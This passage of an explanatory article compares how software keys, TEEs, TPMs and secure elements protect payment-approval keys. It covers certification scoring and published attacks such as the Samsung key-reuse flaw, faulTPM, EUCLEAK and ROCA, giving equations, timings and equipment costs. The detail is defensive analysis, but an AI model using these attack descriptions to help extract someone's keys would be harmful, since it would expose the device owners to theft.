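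Buyers can check what the laboratory evaluated. Under the Commission's rules, the certification report must list the evaluated components with their version numbers, the assumptions about how people will use the product, and relevant threats that the product does not counter. ENISA must also publish the security target, which defines what the manufacturer asked the laboratory to evaluate. If the target is "the integrated circuit and its firmware", the evaluation did not cover the approval program, and the bank cannot use the certificate as evidence that the program is secure.

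The Commission requires a new evaluation if the manufacturer changes the certified part in a way that may weaken the assurance, which can include a bug fix. A device with newer software than the certified version may be safer, but the old test results no longer fully describe it.

### How scores age

The price drop in the invented attack is realistic. ENISA expects to revise its equipment tables because computing power increases, tools become cheaper and new ones appear. It already classes a high-end graphics card as standard equipment. Price is only a guide, and evaluators may also reconsider classing an instrument as "bespoke" if attackers can rent it.

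Scores also fall when the work of inventing an attack stops counting. The time and skill a laboratory spends developing a new kind of attack count towards the score until a date that the certification authorities set. After that date they are left out, because other attackers can start from the finished technique.

The certificate does not change automatically when this happens, but the Commission's rules allow for a reassessment when the threats to an unchanged product change. The certification body may then confirm, extend or withdraw the certificate, and after a withdrawal it may issue a new one with a different scope. Until that reassessment, a certificate from several years ago reflects the attacks and prices of its time. A bank that accepts the same device for a decade should check the certificate's status regularly.

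### Software attacks fit the scale badly

Evaluators also apply the smart-card method to TEEs, mainly because few other established methods exist. O'Donoghue, who chairs the attack experts' group at GlobalPlatform, argues that the method is poorly suited to TEEs. Smart cards often hold keys shared across many devices, run fairly simple software and are hard to update, whereas phones have individual keys, complex software and regular updates. Phone owners are also at greater risk from remote attacks than from physical ones, and counting destroyed samples hardly helps an evaluator assess a remote attack.

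O'Donoghue's example is an exploit against Qualcomm's TEE that combined four vulnerabilities, each worth only 6 to 8 identification points. An evaluator cannot add the four scores. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2020), an earlier edition of the related method for HSMs, expressly forbids this, and ENISA likewise scores the whole attack once. The difficulty of linking the four steps counts only as extra time or expertise.

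Suppose an expert spends three months on such a chain with an ordinary computer and public information. Identification scores 5 points for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment. If anyone can then run the finished program in a few minutes on another phone, exploitation scores 2 points, for a standard computer. The total is 13, too low for any rating. Almost any working software exploit will make a product fail under this table, so the result depends heavily on whether the laboratory finds one in the time it has.

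Attackers may soon be able to do much more in that time. O'Donoghue lists agentic AI as a new topic in judging how long it takes to find a vulnerability and build an exploit. If an agent let a layman do in a day what had taken an expert most of a month, the combined identification points for time and expertise would fall from 8 to 1.

The formula also has no term for how easily an attack scales. A program that steals keys from a million phones over the internet scores the same 13 points as one that needs each phone connected by cable.

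## What do software keys and isolated environments protect against?

Even a software key, the lowest tier, protects against two common attacks. The bank stores only the public key, so a thief who copies the bank's customer records can't use them to sign a payment. The key also resists phishing as well as any other passkey. Replacing passwords with software keys makes a company much safer, as long as no attacker gets code onto the finance manager's laptop.

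If malicious code does run there, it can usually read the key file. Encrypting the file with a password protects the key only until the next approval, when the approval program has to decrypt it into memory. Malware can then copy the key from memory or record the password as the manager types it.

Phones isolate apps from one another, so a malicious app usually has to gain control of the operating system before it can reach another app's key. Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2026) explain in *KeyDroid* that an attacker with root access, meaning full administrative control, can read a software key from memory while an app is using it. The key may stay in memory until the app stops, and phone apps tend to run for a long time.

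Most phones have isolated hardware that protects keys better than software does, but many apps don't use it. Blessing and colleagues analysed 490,119 Android apps and found that 56% of those whose developers report collecting sensitive data made no use of the hardware. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers counted an app as using the hardware even if it referred to it only once. One reason may be that Android's older cryptography functions create software keys by default. Speed is not a good reason to avoid the hardware for approvals, because the TEE was noticeably slower than software only for data above about 5 megabytes, and an approval signs a short hash.

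### Hardened software

White-box cryptography and the other L1+ defences are limited because the program must still contain everything it needs to sign. An attacker who cannot find the key may be able to copy the whole program and run it on another machine. Developers add checks that the program is on the right phone and that nobody is watching it run, but an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify the data those checks rely on. The attacker can also leave the program on the phone and send it payments to sign.

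The FIDO Alliance therefore promises better resistance to "large-scale" software attacks. Hardening works well when it forces a criminal to start again for each app or each new version of an app. It does less for a finance manager whose key can release $50,000, since an attacker may be willing to work for weeks on that one key.

### How a TEE signs without releasing the key

On most Android phones, the TEE relies on TrustZone, a feature of processors designed by Arm. The processor switches between two modes, a "normal world" that runs Android and its apps and a "secure world" that runs a second, much smaller operating system. The hardware blocks everything in the normal world, including Android's kernel, from reading the secure world's memory. The kernel can only place a request in shared memory and hand control to the secure world.

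This separation would be useless if an attacker could replace the secure world's software. The phone therefore starts from the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip. The boot ROM checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each later stage is meant to do the same. An attacker who defeats the first check can defeat all the later ones.

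Suppose the finance manager's banking app keeps its key in a TEE.

1. At enrolment, the app requests a new key. A small secure-world program, which Android calls KeyMint, generates the key and, like StrongBox, gives Android only an encrypted file to store.
2. When the manager approves a payment, the app sends the encrypted file and the data to be signed to KeyMint.
3. KeyMint decrypts the key inside protected memory and checks any conditions attached to it, such as a recent fingerprint match.
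4. KeyMint signs the data and returns only the signature.

The design assumes that a small program contains fewer errors than Android, which is too large to check completely. But KeyMint handles the unencrypted keys, so a single error in it can expose them all.

### Shared and separate processors

TrustZone's two worlds take turns on the same processor and may share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When the secure world uses the cache, it displaces some of the normal world's data, and a program in the normal world can measure the resulting delays. *ARMageddon* (2015) used this effect to observe secure-world activity on an Alcatel phone. The barrier between the two worlds' memory worked as designed on that phone, but it did not stop information from leaking through timing. Samsung's Galaxy S6 already cleared the cache when it switched worlds.

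Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a processor that avoids this kind of sharing because it runs only the Enclave's own software. The Enclave encrypts its share of the working memory with a random key that changes at every start. It also tags each block of that memory to detect changes, and since the A11 chip it has been able to detect someone putting back an old block.

The Enclave also has some protection against physical attacks. Monitoring circuits stop it if the voltage or clock speed leaves the safe range. On recent devices, a separate storage chip counts wrong passcode attempts and erases the data the passcode protects after too many, for example ten on an iPhone. This information comes from Apple's own descriptions of the design, which don't show how long the Enclave would withstand an attack by a well-equipped laboratory.

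AMD and Intel run their firmware TPMs for PCs on a small coprocessor inside the main chip. AMD's coprocessor starts before the main processor, and its TPM stores encrypted data in the flash memory chip that holds the PC's start-up software. Running on a separate coprocessor isolates the TPM from Windows but does not protect it from someone who disturbs the coprocessor's power supply.

### Copying a key and using it

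In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of TEEs on 966 people and found that naming a specific attack the TEE prevents helped most. An explanation for an approval key could be: "Malware that takes over your phone should not be able to copy your key." That is accurate, but many people would wrongly take it to mean that malware cannot approve a payment.

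According to Android's documentation, an attacker who compromises the operating system "might be able to use any app's Android Keystore keys" on the phone but cannot extract them. (Apps reach KeyMint through the Keystore.) The attacker therefore has to keep control of the phone and meet the conditions it enforces each time they use a key, whereas someone with a copy of the key could avoid all of those conditions.

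Blessing and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can only use a key may do limited damage, because they may be able to decrypt only the data on that phone. This is less reassuring for an approval key, because the damage happens at the bank, where a single signature is enough to lose the $50,000.

Protection therefore depends heavily on the conditions the app sets when it creates the key. One option makes the key available for a period after the manager authenticates. Malware can wait for the manager to unlock the phone and then request unlimited signatures during that period. The stricter option requires authentication for every signature. Malware then has to trick the manager each time, for example by substituting a different payment for the one the manager means to approve with a genuine fingerprint prompt.

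The app can also refuse the lock-screen PIN and accept only a fingerprint or face. By default, Android permanently disables such a key if anyone enrols a new fingerprint, so a thief who knows the PIN cannot use the key by adding their own. For large payments, a fingerprint-only key that requires a match for every signature is the better choice. These settings help only if the app was free of malware when it created the key, because malware could have created a key with no conditions.

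### Four attacks

Researchers have repeatedly shown that attackers can get past these barriers. Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool (2022), in *Trust Dies in Darkness*, extracted keys from Samsung phones using software alone. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, opened PCs and extracted the contents of AMD's firmware TPM.

Two more recent attacks come from the Donjon, Ledger's research laboratory. Ledger sells hardware wallets, so it benefits when people distrust phones. Ledger's *Is Your Smartphone's Hardware Safe?* (2025) describes how the laboratory took control of a phone processor designed by the Taiwanese company MediaTek. *Critical MediaTek flaw lets attackers steal phone crypto* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a faster attack that needs only a USB cable.

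| Target | Access | Time and equipment | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S9, S10, S20 and S21 | Privileged malicious code on the phone; no physical access | Software only | Copies of private keys | Updates in August and October 2021 |
| PCs with AMD Ryzen processors (Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations) | The opened PC | Two to three hours with practice; under $200 | Everything stored in or protected by the TPM | None for existing chips |
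| MediaTek Dimensity 7300 phone processor | The opened phone | Minutes, after about three months of research; fault-injection tools with open-source designs | Full control before Android starts | None for existing chips |
| Nothing CMF Phone 1, which has a MediaTek processor | The phone, switched off and connected by USB | 45 seconds; a laptop | PIN, decrypted storage and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets | Software update in 2026 |

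### Samsung: an error in the trusted program

The Samsung attack needed neither physical access nor control of Android's kernel. It exploited a mistake in how the secure-world program encrypted keys before giving them to Android to store. The program encrypted each key K as C = K ⊕ S, where S is a string of random-looking bits and ⊕ flips each bit of K that lines up with a 1 in S. This is secure only if the program never uses the same S twice.

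Samsung let software in the normal world choose a value that helped to determine S. An attacker could therefore make the program encrypt a key that the attacker already knew, K₂, with the same S that protected the finance manager's key, K₁. The attacker then had both encrypted files, C₁ and C₂, and could cancel out S:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ ⊕ K₂ = (K₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (K₂ ⊕ S) ⊕ K₂ = K₁

This exposed every such key on the Galaxy S9. From the S10 onwards, Samsung mixed a fresh random value into the encryption of each key, which should have solved the problem. But the older method remained in the program, and malware could request it whenever an app created a key. On those phones, only keys that the manager had enrolled before the malware arrived were safe.

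Shakevsky and colleagues exploited the flaw on a Galaxy S10 to copy a login key from a sample FIDO app, then used the copy to log in without the owner's consent. A fingerprint requirement would not have helped, because the secure-world program enforces it and the copied key can be used without that program. The researchers estimate that the flaws affected about 100 million devices. Samsung's phones had a Common Criteria certificate for mobile devices at the time.

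Samsung released each fix about three months after the researchers' report. An update stops further copying but doesn't protect a key that somebody has already copied, so the bank has to revoke that key and enrol a new one.

Flaws outside the secure world can also expose its contents. The security company Quarkslab combined several flaws in the start-up software of Samsung devices, which let it read anything in the secure world's memory, including Keystore keys.

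### AMD: a fault in the first check

The AMD attack used fault injection. With $195 of equipment, Jacob and colleagues caused brief drops in voltage that made the coprocessor accept false start-up software. They used that software to obtain a secret unique to the chip, which let them decrypt everything the TPM had stored, including private keys.

Because the secret never changes, someone who handles a laptop before delivery could extract it then and return much later for the keys. On the second visit, they would need only a copy of the PC's flash memory, which took the researchers about 15 minutes to process.

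The attack also removes the TPM's limit on PIN guesses. Windows can set a TPM to allow one guess every ten minutes after 32 failures. Jacob and colleagues estimate that finding a typical four-digit PIN takes about 512 guesses, because people choose predictable numbers. That many guesses would take about three and a half days at the limited rate, but half a second on a graphics card, which can make 1,000 guesses a second against BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption.

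After this attack, BitLocker still makes the attacker guess the PIN, because it uses the PIN to encrypt the disk key as well as having the TPM check it. If a program relies on the TPM alone to check the PIN, the PIN no longer protects it. Nor would a PIN protect an approval key held in the TPM, since the thief would have the private key and could use it without entering the PIN.

A separate TPM chip is safer for an approval key, but not for every secret. In BitLocker's default set-up, the TPM sends the disk key to the main processor at each start. With a separate chip, the key travels over wires on the circuit board, where a thief can read it with fairly cheap equipment. A firmware TPM has no such exposed wires, so Jacob and colleagues consider it safer in this case. A signing key never leaves the TPM, and they knew of no attack that had extracted the full contents of a separate TPM chip.

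AMD can fix the weakness only in new chips. Intel's equivalent coprocessor now has circuits that detect such faults, and Apple says it has added similar ones to the Secure Enclave.

### MediaTek: two ways in

Ledger's researchers used electromagnetic pulses to make the Dimensity 7300's boot ROM skip a security check. Each attempt took about a second and succeeded between 0.1% and 1% of the time, so success took roughly 2 to 17 minutes on average. The researchers could then run their own code at the processor's highest privilege level, above Android. They did not report extracting an approval key, but the isolation between the normal and secure worlds is no longer reliable once an attacker has that much control.

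MediaTek replied that such attacks were out of scope because it had designed the chip for consumer products, "not for applications such as finance". That is a reasonable limit for a chip maker to set, but banks worldwide put approval apps on consumer phones, and so rely on protection against theft that the chip's manufacturer does not claim to provide.

Ledger's commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about its broader conclusion that people should keep keys in secure elements. Other evidence makes the weakness itself plausible. *There's a Hole in Your SoC*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes using fault injection to get past the signature check on a different MediaTek chip.

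The USB attack of March 2026 exploited a software error, so MediaTek could repair it. The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026) gives the researchers' estimate that the attack could affect 25% of Android phones. The flaw appears to be CVE-2026-20435, which MediaTek's *March 2026 Product Security Bulletin* (2026) lists for 35 chips. Tenable's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026) gives it a severity of 4.6 out of 10, or "medium". The score is lower because the attacker must have the phone in hand, but anyone who picks up a finance manager's lost phone meets that condition.

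The demonstration recovered the secret phrases from which software wallets can recreate their keys, so it is strongest as evidence against software keys. A key inside the TEE is harder to attack. But the attack also revealed the phone's PIN, which a thief can use to unlock the phone and sign with any TEE key that accepts the PIN. The thief should still be unable to sign with a key that accepts only a fingerprint.

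### What AI does to a barrier made of software

The barrier around a TEE is partly circuitry and partly code, including the start-up programs, the secure world's operating system and KeyMint. AI agents that can read and test code make it easier to search all this code for errors. A remote attacker usually needs one flaw to take over Android and another to break into the TEE, and AI can help find both.

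MediaTek's March bulletin lists 21 flaws, which gives an idea of how many there are to find. Seven were rated high, and people outside the company reported 19. Nine were in display software and only one was in the preloader, the program that runs straight after the boot ROM. MediaTek knew of no criminal use of any of them. The bulletin does not identify the tools the finders used, so it does not show what share of the flaws AI helped to find.

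The Samsung research suggests that AI could make the most difference in analysing undocumented code. Samsung had published almost nothing about its design, so Shakevsky and colleagues had to work out how it functioned from the compiled code of 26 firmware versions. This was the hard part, and AI agents can do much of it. The error they found was reusing S, which cryptographers had warned against for decades. Manufacturers that rely on secrecy to slow attackers down should expect it to delay them less.

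Hardened software is probably even more exposed, because an attacker could run many agents for far longer than a laboratory is allowed in the L1+ test. Physical attacks will change less. AI can shorten the preparation, such as working out how AMD's TPM encrypts its data, but somebody still has to obtain the laptop and attach the probes.

Manufacturers can use the same tools, and they have the source code. Whether that helps the finance manager depends largely on how quickly fixes reach the phone. MediaTek gives phone makers its patches at least two months before it publishes the flaws, but some phones get updates late or never. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find what changed, and agents make this easier too. Errors in a boot ROM stay for the life of the chip. Ledger cites checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of older iPhones that Apple could remove only from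 later chips.

A TEE may become harder for malware to break while the phone gets updates, as manufacturers find and fix errors, but it will become easier to break once the updates stop. Its FIDO level and Android security level would be the same in both cases, so a bank that accepts TEE keys should also limit how old the phone's software may be.

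## How does a secure element resist someone who holds it?

A TEE shares a processor and memory with the rest of the phone, so someone who opens the phone has many places to attack. Designers of secure elements assume that the attacker has the chip on a workbench, and part of their defence is to keep the chip simple. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a "simpler-is-safer" rule, under which a secure element creates keys, stores them, signs with them and does little else, leaving less to attack and audit. The hardware also tends to look dated, because certification delays every new version.

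An attacker who holds the chip can try to read its contents, disturb its work, measure it while it works, or guess the owner's PIN. Each attack needs its own defences.

### Reading the contents

A secure element has its processor and memory on a single piece of silicon, called a die, so an attacker can't tap wires between them on the circuit board. The attacker has to remove the packaging and work on the die itself.

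With the right instruments, a laboratory can still touch a needle to a wire inside the chip. Manufacturers therefore cover the circuit with a metal shield, often a dense mesh of fine wires in the top layer. The chip sends signals through the mesh. If someone cuts a wire to get underneath, the signal doesn't arrive, and the chip stops working or erases its keys. A skilled laboratory can sometimes bridge the cut, so a shield mostly makes the attack slower and more likely to destroy the chip.

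Encrypted memory makes a successful probe less useful. The SLE78, the Infineon chip in the YubiKey 5 Series, has a unit that encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it on the way out. An attacker who reads the memory gets encrypted data and still has to find the key or probe the processor while it works on the decrypted data.

### Disturbing the computation

Suppose the chip signs only if the typed PIN matches the correct one. If a brief drop in voltage makes the processor skip that check, the chip will accept any PIN. This method, called fault injection, defeated AMD's firmware TPM.

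Voltage sensors stop the chip when its power supply leaves the normal range. An internal clock keeps an attacker from supplying the timing signal and speeding it up for one cycle so that a step does not finish properly. Temperature sensors detect heating that causes errors, or cooling that helps memory keep its contents after the power goes off. Light sensors can detect that someone has opened the package, and may also detect a laser, which can change a value at a chosen point on the chip.

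Products differ in how many of these defences they include. Hériveaux's *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* describes an attack on the ATECC508A, a chip that one version of the Coldcard cryptocurrency wallet used to protect its keys. The chip had voltage sensors, a metal shield over the top and an internal clock, but no defence against lasers. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an infrared laser can reach the circuit from the back, which the shield doesn't cover. Hériveaux used a laser to make the chip release a protected secret.

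Since no set of sensors catches every fault, secure elements also repeat important calculations and compare the results. The SLE78 has two processors that can check each other's results. An attacker then has to cause the same error twice, at exactly the right moments, without triggering a sensor.

### Measuring the computation

In a side-channel attack, the attacker records how long each of the chip's steps takes, how much power it uses or what radio signals it emits, and works out the secret from these measurements. The attack doesn't disturb the chip's work.

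Signing is particularly exposed because of the mathematics. Security keys usually sign passkey logins with a method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip chooses a new secret number k, called a nonce, and outputs two numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant, then

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, mod N. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

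d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod N

An attacker who learns even a few bits of k from each of several signatures may be able to recover the key. The chip must therefore protect k as carefully as the key itself, even though it uses each value of k only once and then discards it.

One defence is to make each calculation take the same time whatever the secret is. Another is masking, in which the chip disguises the secret with a random number before calculating with it. To find k⁻¹ for a secret k, for example, the chip can choose a random m, calculate (k·m)⁻¹ and multiply the result by m. An attacker who measures the inversion learns at most k·m, and m changes every time.

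The same signature algorithm can be much easier to attack when it runs in ordinary software on a phone's main processor than when it runs in a secure element. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) reports leaks from the ECDSA code in OpenSSL and libgcrypt, two widely used cryptographic libraries. The test devices included a Fairphone 4. The developers of both libraries exclude physical side-channel attacks from their threat models, so they had not promised to prevent these leaks.

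### Guessing the PIN

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so it protects a stolen device only if something limits the guesses. With a limit of ten, a thief guessing at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding the PIN.

The secure element itself has to keep the count of failed PIN attempts. If the host keeps it, malware can reset it, and if an ordinary memory chip keeps it, a thief may be able to restore an earlier copy. A chip that checks the PIN before recording a failure also lets a thief cut the power before the failure is recorded. In June 2025, Ledger reported that abruptly cutting the power to cards from Tangem, a competing wallet maker, made it possible to keep guessing. A safer design records a failed attempt before it checks the PIN and removes the record only if the PIN is correct.

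### Evidence, resistance and response

The US standard FIPS 140-3 distinguishes three kinds of physical protection. Tamper evidence shows that someone has opened a device, as a broken seal does. Tamper resistance makes the device hard to open. Tamper response erases its keys when someone opens it. The standard has four levels, and the table gives their physical requirements as summarised by atsec, a company that evaluates security products.

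| Level | Physical protection | What it means for a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Nothing stops or records the opening of the device |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering | The owner can see the damage, if the device comes back and the owner looks |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and a response when covers or doors open; sensors or tests for abnormal voltage and temperature | Opening the device is hard and may erase the keys |
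| 4 | An envelope around the whole module that detects penetration and responds; mandatory sensors; protection against fault injection | An attack from any side should erase the keys |

Tamper response needs electricity. While a stolen USB key is unplugged, its sensors cannot detect a drill and its processor cannot erase anything. Small authorisation devices therefore depend mainly on tamper resistance when they are switched off. An HSM in a data centre can run its sensors continuously, with a battery for power cuts, and the upper FIPS levels fit this kind of device best. Keyfactor's *The FIPS 140-3 deadline* describes the usual practice of putting high-value keys in an HSM validated to a suitable level.

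An HSM is better suited to the bank's own signing keys, or to keys that identify automated programs, than to a person's approval. It typically signs when an authorised program sends a request, and that program may be running on a compromised server. Yubico (2026) markets its small YubiHSM 2 FIPS, which gained FIPS 140-3 validation in June, for keys and "non-human identities". The finance manager's company could reasonably keep the agent's own credentials in such a device, but it would need a separate way to obtain the manager's consent.

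The word "validated" means little without the level. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* also covers software, and the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, holds an active level 1 certificate. On it, NIST marks both physical security and non-invasive security, which concerns side channels, as "N/A". A key stored in a file on the manager's laptop could therefore come from a FIPS-validated product.

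FIPS testing also differs from the attack-potential scoring used for smart cards. It mainly checks the product against a list of requirements, whereas a smart-card laboratory looks for the attack that succeeds with the least effort. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), for example, requires testers to confirm that a diagram shows every processor, memory and connection in the module. *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (808bits, 2026) describes a FIPS-certified YubiKey that was weaker than the consumer model because the self-tests required by FIPS had introduced a flaw.

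*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to Historical status on 21 September 2026. US agencies may keep using those products, and NIST supports buying more of them for existing systems, but new systems need a FIPS 140-3 certificate. The change does not mean that anyone has broken the older devices, and it is not a revocation, which would require agencies to stop using them.

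Replacements were slow to arrive. In July, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, counted 285 products under review for FIPS 140-3 and another 234 still in laboratories. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports 854 FIPS 140-3 certificate records by December. A bank choosing between an older level 3 device and a newer level 1 product should not assume the newer certificate means better physical protection.

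### Wallets without a secure element

Cryptocurrency wallets show what happens when a device lacks these defences. They are authorisation devices because they hold a key and use it to sign each payment once the owner approves it. Thieves have a strong motive to attack them because nobody can reverse a payment.

The Trezor One and Trezor Model T stored their secrets in a microcontroller, a cheap general-purpose chip of the kind found in household appliances. In 2020 Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange with its own security laboratory, used fault injection to extract the encrypted seed, the secret from which a wallet derives all its keys. The attack required 15 minutes with the device and several hundred dollars of equipment. Kraken estimated that someone could mass-produce a simple tool for the attack and sell it for about $75.

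The PIN was one to nine digits long and added little protection. The attacker could guess it on another computer with no limit on attempts, as in the attack on AMD's TPM.

According to The Block's *Kraken Security Labs*, the flaw was inherent in the hardware and no update could remove it. Owners could protect themselves with a passphrase, an extra secret that the wallet does not store. If the passphrase is long, even a complete copy of the chip's memory is not enough to spend the money.

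### A strong chip beside a weaker one

Trezor added a secure element to its next generation of wallets. The Trezor Safe 3, released in late 2023, has an Infineon Optiga Trust M with an EAL6+ certificate alongside a microcontroller. The secure element checks the PIN, counts wrong attempts and withholds the wallet's secrets until it receives the correct PIN. Ledger's *Why Secure Elements make a crucial difference to Hardware Wallet Security* (2025) concludes that this design defeats the cheap attacks on stolen wallets. This favourable finding is more convincing because Ledger competes with Trezor.

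But the Optiga runs fixed software from Infineon and cannot sign cryptocurrency payments, so the microcontroller has to. The microcontroller belongs to a family of chips with known weaknesses to fault injection. Ledger's researchers removed it from the circuit board, extracted a secret it shared with the secure element, replaced its software and soldered it back. The altered wallet still passed Trezor's authenticity check, because the secure element could prove only its own origin and that the microcontroller knew the shared secret. The researchers also got past a separate check of the microcontroller's software.

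An attacker could use this to tamper with a wallet before its owner receives it. The altered software could, for example, create seeds with only 32 bits of randomness, which allows about 4.3 billion possible seeds. The owner would see a normal recovery phrase, but the attacker could list every possible seed, watch the matching accounts and take any money that appeared, without touching the wallet again.

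Bitcoin News' *Trezor wallet vulnerability* reports that Trezor replied that customers' funds were safe and that they did not need to do anything. That is a fair answer for someone whose wallet had not been tampered with before it was stolen, but it is less reassuring for someone who bought one from an unknown reseller. The later Trezor Safe 5 has a newer microcontroller designed with fault injection in mind, and nobody had published such an attack on that chip by March 2025.

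An approval device would have the same problem if an ordinary microcontroller prepared the payment record and the secure element signed whatever it received. Altered software on the microcontroller could then change the payee. A buyer therefore needs to know which chip does each job, as well as whether the device contains a secure element.

Using several chips can also make a device safer if a thief has to defeat more than one of them. On 3 June 2026, Trezor and its sister company Tropic Square disclosed a flaw in the TROPIC01, a secure element in the Trezor Safe 7. Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet* reports that Ledger's researchers had used a laser to get past the chip's check on its own software. Tropic Square cannot repair chips already sold and is producing a hardened version. But the TROPIC01 is one of three independent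 layers of protection and does not store the wallet's keys, backups or PIN, so Trezor says funds remain safe.

### Certified chips that leaked their keys

Chips with respected certificates have failed too. Roche names ROCA and TPM-FAIL, neither of which required opening a chip, as probably the most important recent attacks on such chips by independent researchers.

Nemec and colleagues published ROCA in 2017. It concerned RSA, an older signature method in which the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. To create keys faster, Infineon's library chose primes of a special form:

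p = c·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

The chip built each RSA prime from a known product of small primes and two secret numbers, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. An attacker could compute a private key from the public key alone, so the chip's shields and sensors made no difference. For 2,048-bit keys, a common size, the researchers estimated that this would take one processor up to about 140 years, but an attacker could divide the work among thousands of rented processors. Estonia had to replace the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. Passkeys that use ECDSA were not at risk from this flaw.

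In TPM-FAIL (2020), Moghimi and colleagues measured how long TPMs took to produce signatures. The time depended slightly on the nonce, so by timing many signatures they could calculate the private key. This worked against Intel's firmware TPM and a separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics with a Common Criteria certificate. With code running on the PC, they recovered a key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes. They also recovered a server's key over a fast network in five hours. For a bank, this is the more worrying kind of failure, because malware on the finance manager's laptop might extract a key that the TPM was supposed to protect.

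The next two attacks did need the device. Lomne and Roche (2021), in *A Side Journey to Titan*, recovered a private key from Google's Titan security key by measuring the radio emissions of its NXP secure element. The attacker needs the opened device for about 10 hours and can do the remaining 6 hours of calculation after returning it. Tangem's *Side-Channel Analysis on Secure Elements* says the equipment costs about $13,000 and that opening the plastic case leaves visible damage.

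Roche's attack on the YubiKey 5 Series, EUCLEAK, cut the time needed with the device to a few minutes. The calculations afterwards took about 24 hours, though Roche thinks better software could reduce this to less than an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but believes a cheaper one would have been enough.

| Attack and target | Access | Time and equipment | Result | Repair |
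|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017): RSA keys created by Infineon chips | The public key only | Up to about 140 processor-years for a 2,048-bit key; rented computers | Private key | Corrected library; owners had to replace their keys |
| TPM-FAIL (2020): TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics | Code on the PC or, in one test on Intel's TPM, a network connection | 4 to 20 minutes locally or five hours remotely for Intel's; an ordinary computer | Private key | Firmware updates and corrected chips |
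| Titan (2021): Google security key with an NXP chip | The opened device | About 10 hours with the device and 6 without it; about $13,000 | Copy of the key for one account | Newer chip families |
| EUCLEAK (2024): YubiKey 5 Series with an Infineon chip | The opened device | A few minutes with the device and about 24 hours without it; €10,000 to €40,000 | Copy of the key for one account | Corrected library; new YubiKeys from firmware 5.7; none for older ones |

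### How EUCLEAK escaped about 80 evaluations

The flaw was in the calculation of k⁻¹. Infineon's code used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which works by repeated division, and the time each step took depended on the numbers involved. Infineon had masked k by multiplying it by a number m, but as Roche explains, m was only 32 bits long. An attacker could work out k·m from the timing, then use a computer to try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of m until one led to a private key that matched the public key.

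Roche needed two years to get this far. The YubiKey does not let anyone choose or see its private keys, so Roche first studied a cheap smart card with a similar Infineon chip that accepted the researcher's own programs and keys. The card could also check signatures. Because checking involves no secrets, developers sometimes relax their countermeasures there to save time, which can make the code easier to study.

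Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. From 2010 to 2024, the affected chips and code went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest. The laboratories have a plausible excuse, because evaluators concentrate on known types of attack and Roche believes that nobody had previously shown a side-channel attack on this form of Euclid's algorithm. But researchers had already attacked a closely related form, and Roche could see from early recordings that the computation time varied. Evaluations that share the same assumptions provide much less evidence of security than the same number of independent ones.

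Infineon learned of the flaw in April 2024 and confirmed a patch in July. Yubico had already moved new YubiKeys to a different cryptographic library in May, with firmware 5.7, and Roche checked that new devices no longer leaked. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so every older one still has the flaw. The flaw also affects devices other than USB keys. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-31724* (2024) lists the YubiHSM 2 with firmware below 2.4.0 as vulnerable, and Roche found the same leak in Infineon's TPMs and in the Optiga Trust M, the chip in the Trezor Safe 3. The Safe 3 does not sign payments with its Optiga, so the leak mainly threatens the key that proves where the wallet came from.

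*Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at NCC Group reproduced the attack after a request in late 2024, starting from Roche's published work. An attacker therefore no longer needs to spend the two years it took to invent.

### What a thief still has to spend

To copy the key that a manager uses for bank approvals, an attacker would have to take the manager's YubiKey, open it, measure it while it signs, and return it in a convincing case before the manager noticed it was missing. If the bank requires user verification, the attacker also needs the PIN to make the device sign. A bank that checks the signature counter may later find that two devices are using the same key, though possibly only after the money has been sent.

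An attacker can spread the cost of the equipment over many victims. A €10,000 set-up costs €500 per victim over 20 victims, and a single $50,000 payment would cover it several times over. But the attacker must still obtain each device and keep it undisturbed for long enough to attack it. A secure element imposes this effort and delay for every key, so attacks on it rarely scale as software exploits do. ROCA and TPM-FAIL are the exceptions, because those flaws let attackers avoid the physical work.

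Roche and NinjaLab, the company behind both the Titan and YubiKey research, say that using an affected key is still safer than using none, since these keys mainly exist to stop phishing. This is sound advice for most people. NinjaLab also advised people to switch to a key without a known flaw if they face an attacker willing to make the effort. A finance manager who can release large payments may well be in that group, and replacing an old YubiKey costs far less than paying one fraudulent invoice.

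## Does the approver see what is being signed?

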